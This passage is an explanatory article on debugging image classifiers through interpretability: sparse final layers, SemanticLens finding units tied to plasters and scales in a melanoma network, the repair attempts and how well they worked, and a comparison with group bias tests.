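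The Chinese-character unit is an inherited filter with no legitimate use in the new task. It could go unnoticed, because a hospital that collected top-activating images only from its own X-rays might never see a Chinese character. But the unit's survival doesn't prove that the network uses it for diagnosis. Testing that would require ablating the unit or adding characters to X-rays.

### Fewer units to inspect

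An ordinary final layer gives every class a weight for each of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50, so a fault could involve any of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the filters unchanged and trained a new final layer with a penalty on its weights $\beta_i$:

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \alpha\sum_i |\beta_i|\Big)$$

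The second sum is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, because a weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units per class gave nearly the same accuracy.

| Final layer | All units | Only the ten with the largest weights | Only the other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

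The last two columns matter most for someone looking for faults. A developer who inspects the top ten units of the ordinary layer misses much of what the network relies on, whereas the top ten units of the sparse layer account for nearly all of the network's accuracy.

The sparse layer also made the network easier for people to predict. Online workers saw pictures of five units used for a class, without the class's name, and chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

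Wong and colleagues then asked workers to describe what strongly activating images had in common, and whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. One unit used for "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences, which often surround baseball fields. Adding a fence to a photograph of something else could make the network classify it as "ballplayer". Salman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the same kind of pattern carried over to CIFAR-10, so people can find the kind of fault that transfers by inspecting units.

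The researchers corrected more than 30% of the sparse network's errors by setting a single unit to zero for each affected image. This helps explain individual mistakes but doesn't repair the network, because removing the unit for every image could cause new errors.

### Repairing a skin cancer network

SemanticLens, a tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, lets developers search a network's units by typing a description. It collects the image regions that most activate each unit, converts them into lists of numbers with CLIP or a similar model, and averages the lists. It then converts the description the same way and returns the units whose averages are most similar to the resulting list. A search of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for "watermark" found units that respond to text printed over photographs.

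*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes how researchers found a fault in a VGG-16 trained to separate melanoma from other skin conditions, and how they tried to correct it. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin images to compare the network's units with a list of descriptions, some medically relevant and others not. Some units matched real signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, but unit 403 responded to measurement scales, unit 508 to blue plasters and unit 272 to reddened skin.

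The team then estimated how much these units contributed to the network's answers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", and scales counted slightly more towards melanoma. A plaster beside a melanoma could therefore make the network miss the melanoma.

They tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output, having labelled all 40 as responding to irrelevant features. In the second, they retrained the network after removing training images that contained the artefacts and pasting artificial ones onto other images at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

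Accuracy on test images without artefacts rose with both repairs, most clearly for melanoma, where it went from 71.4% to 72.8%. In the more important test, the researchers added artefacts to clean images. When they gave the images a red tint, the network with 40 units removed still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on conditions other than melanoma. Only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts.

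Reading the units therefore helped to identify the fault and the images responsible for it, but removing those units did not fix it, probably because the remaining units carried much of the same information. The example also doesn't show how to repair an inherited fault, since the network could have learned about plasters and scales from the skin images themselves.

### Whether simpler tests would find the same faults

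Sceptics can point out that the SemanticLens researchers listed scales, plasters and red skin because earlier studies had already reported them as problems. A developer who suspects plasters can paste one onto test images and measure the change in accuracy without inspecting any units. The researchers used this kind of test to judge their own repairs.

Comparing a network's errors across groups of people can also expose a fault and show whether a repair has worked. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify faces by gender, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to recognise attributes such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network wrongly reported the attribute. For four of 11 attributes, this network was more biased than any of three networks pretrained on less gendered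 tasks.

The remedy was to change the mix of fine-tuning images. In one case, modestly changing the correlation between the attribute and gender nearly halved the bias without reducing performance. Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found some faults harder to remove because they had frozen layers. For a hospital that can fine-tune the whole network, choosing better images may be more practical than editing filters.

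Group tests, however, work only for groups that someone has thought to label. Wong and colleagues give an example from language models, in which developers had retrained a toxic-comment classifier to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. Reading the features in a sparse final layer showed that the classifier now treated such words as evidence *against* toxicity, a fault that the retraining had either left behind or created. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment made the sparse version classify it as non-toxic 74.4% of the time, and the standard version 62.2%.

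This supports using both methods, but it doesn't fairly compare them. Neither Wong and colleagues nor the SemanticLens researchers compared developers who read units with developers who only ran group tests. A planted fault like the yellow square would suit such a comparison because the experimenters would know what each team should find.

Explanations may also make doctors trust a network more without helping them decide better. In one of DeepMiner's examples, the network wrongly classified a benign mass as malignant, while the explanation listed "calcified vessels", a benign sign, in the same place. A radiologist might take this as a reason to overrule the network, or as reassurance that it had detected something real. Wu and colleagues didn't test which happens, or whether radiologists diagnose more accurately with the explanations. Measuring doctors' confidence would not answer these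 questions, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Colin and colleagues' experiments.
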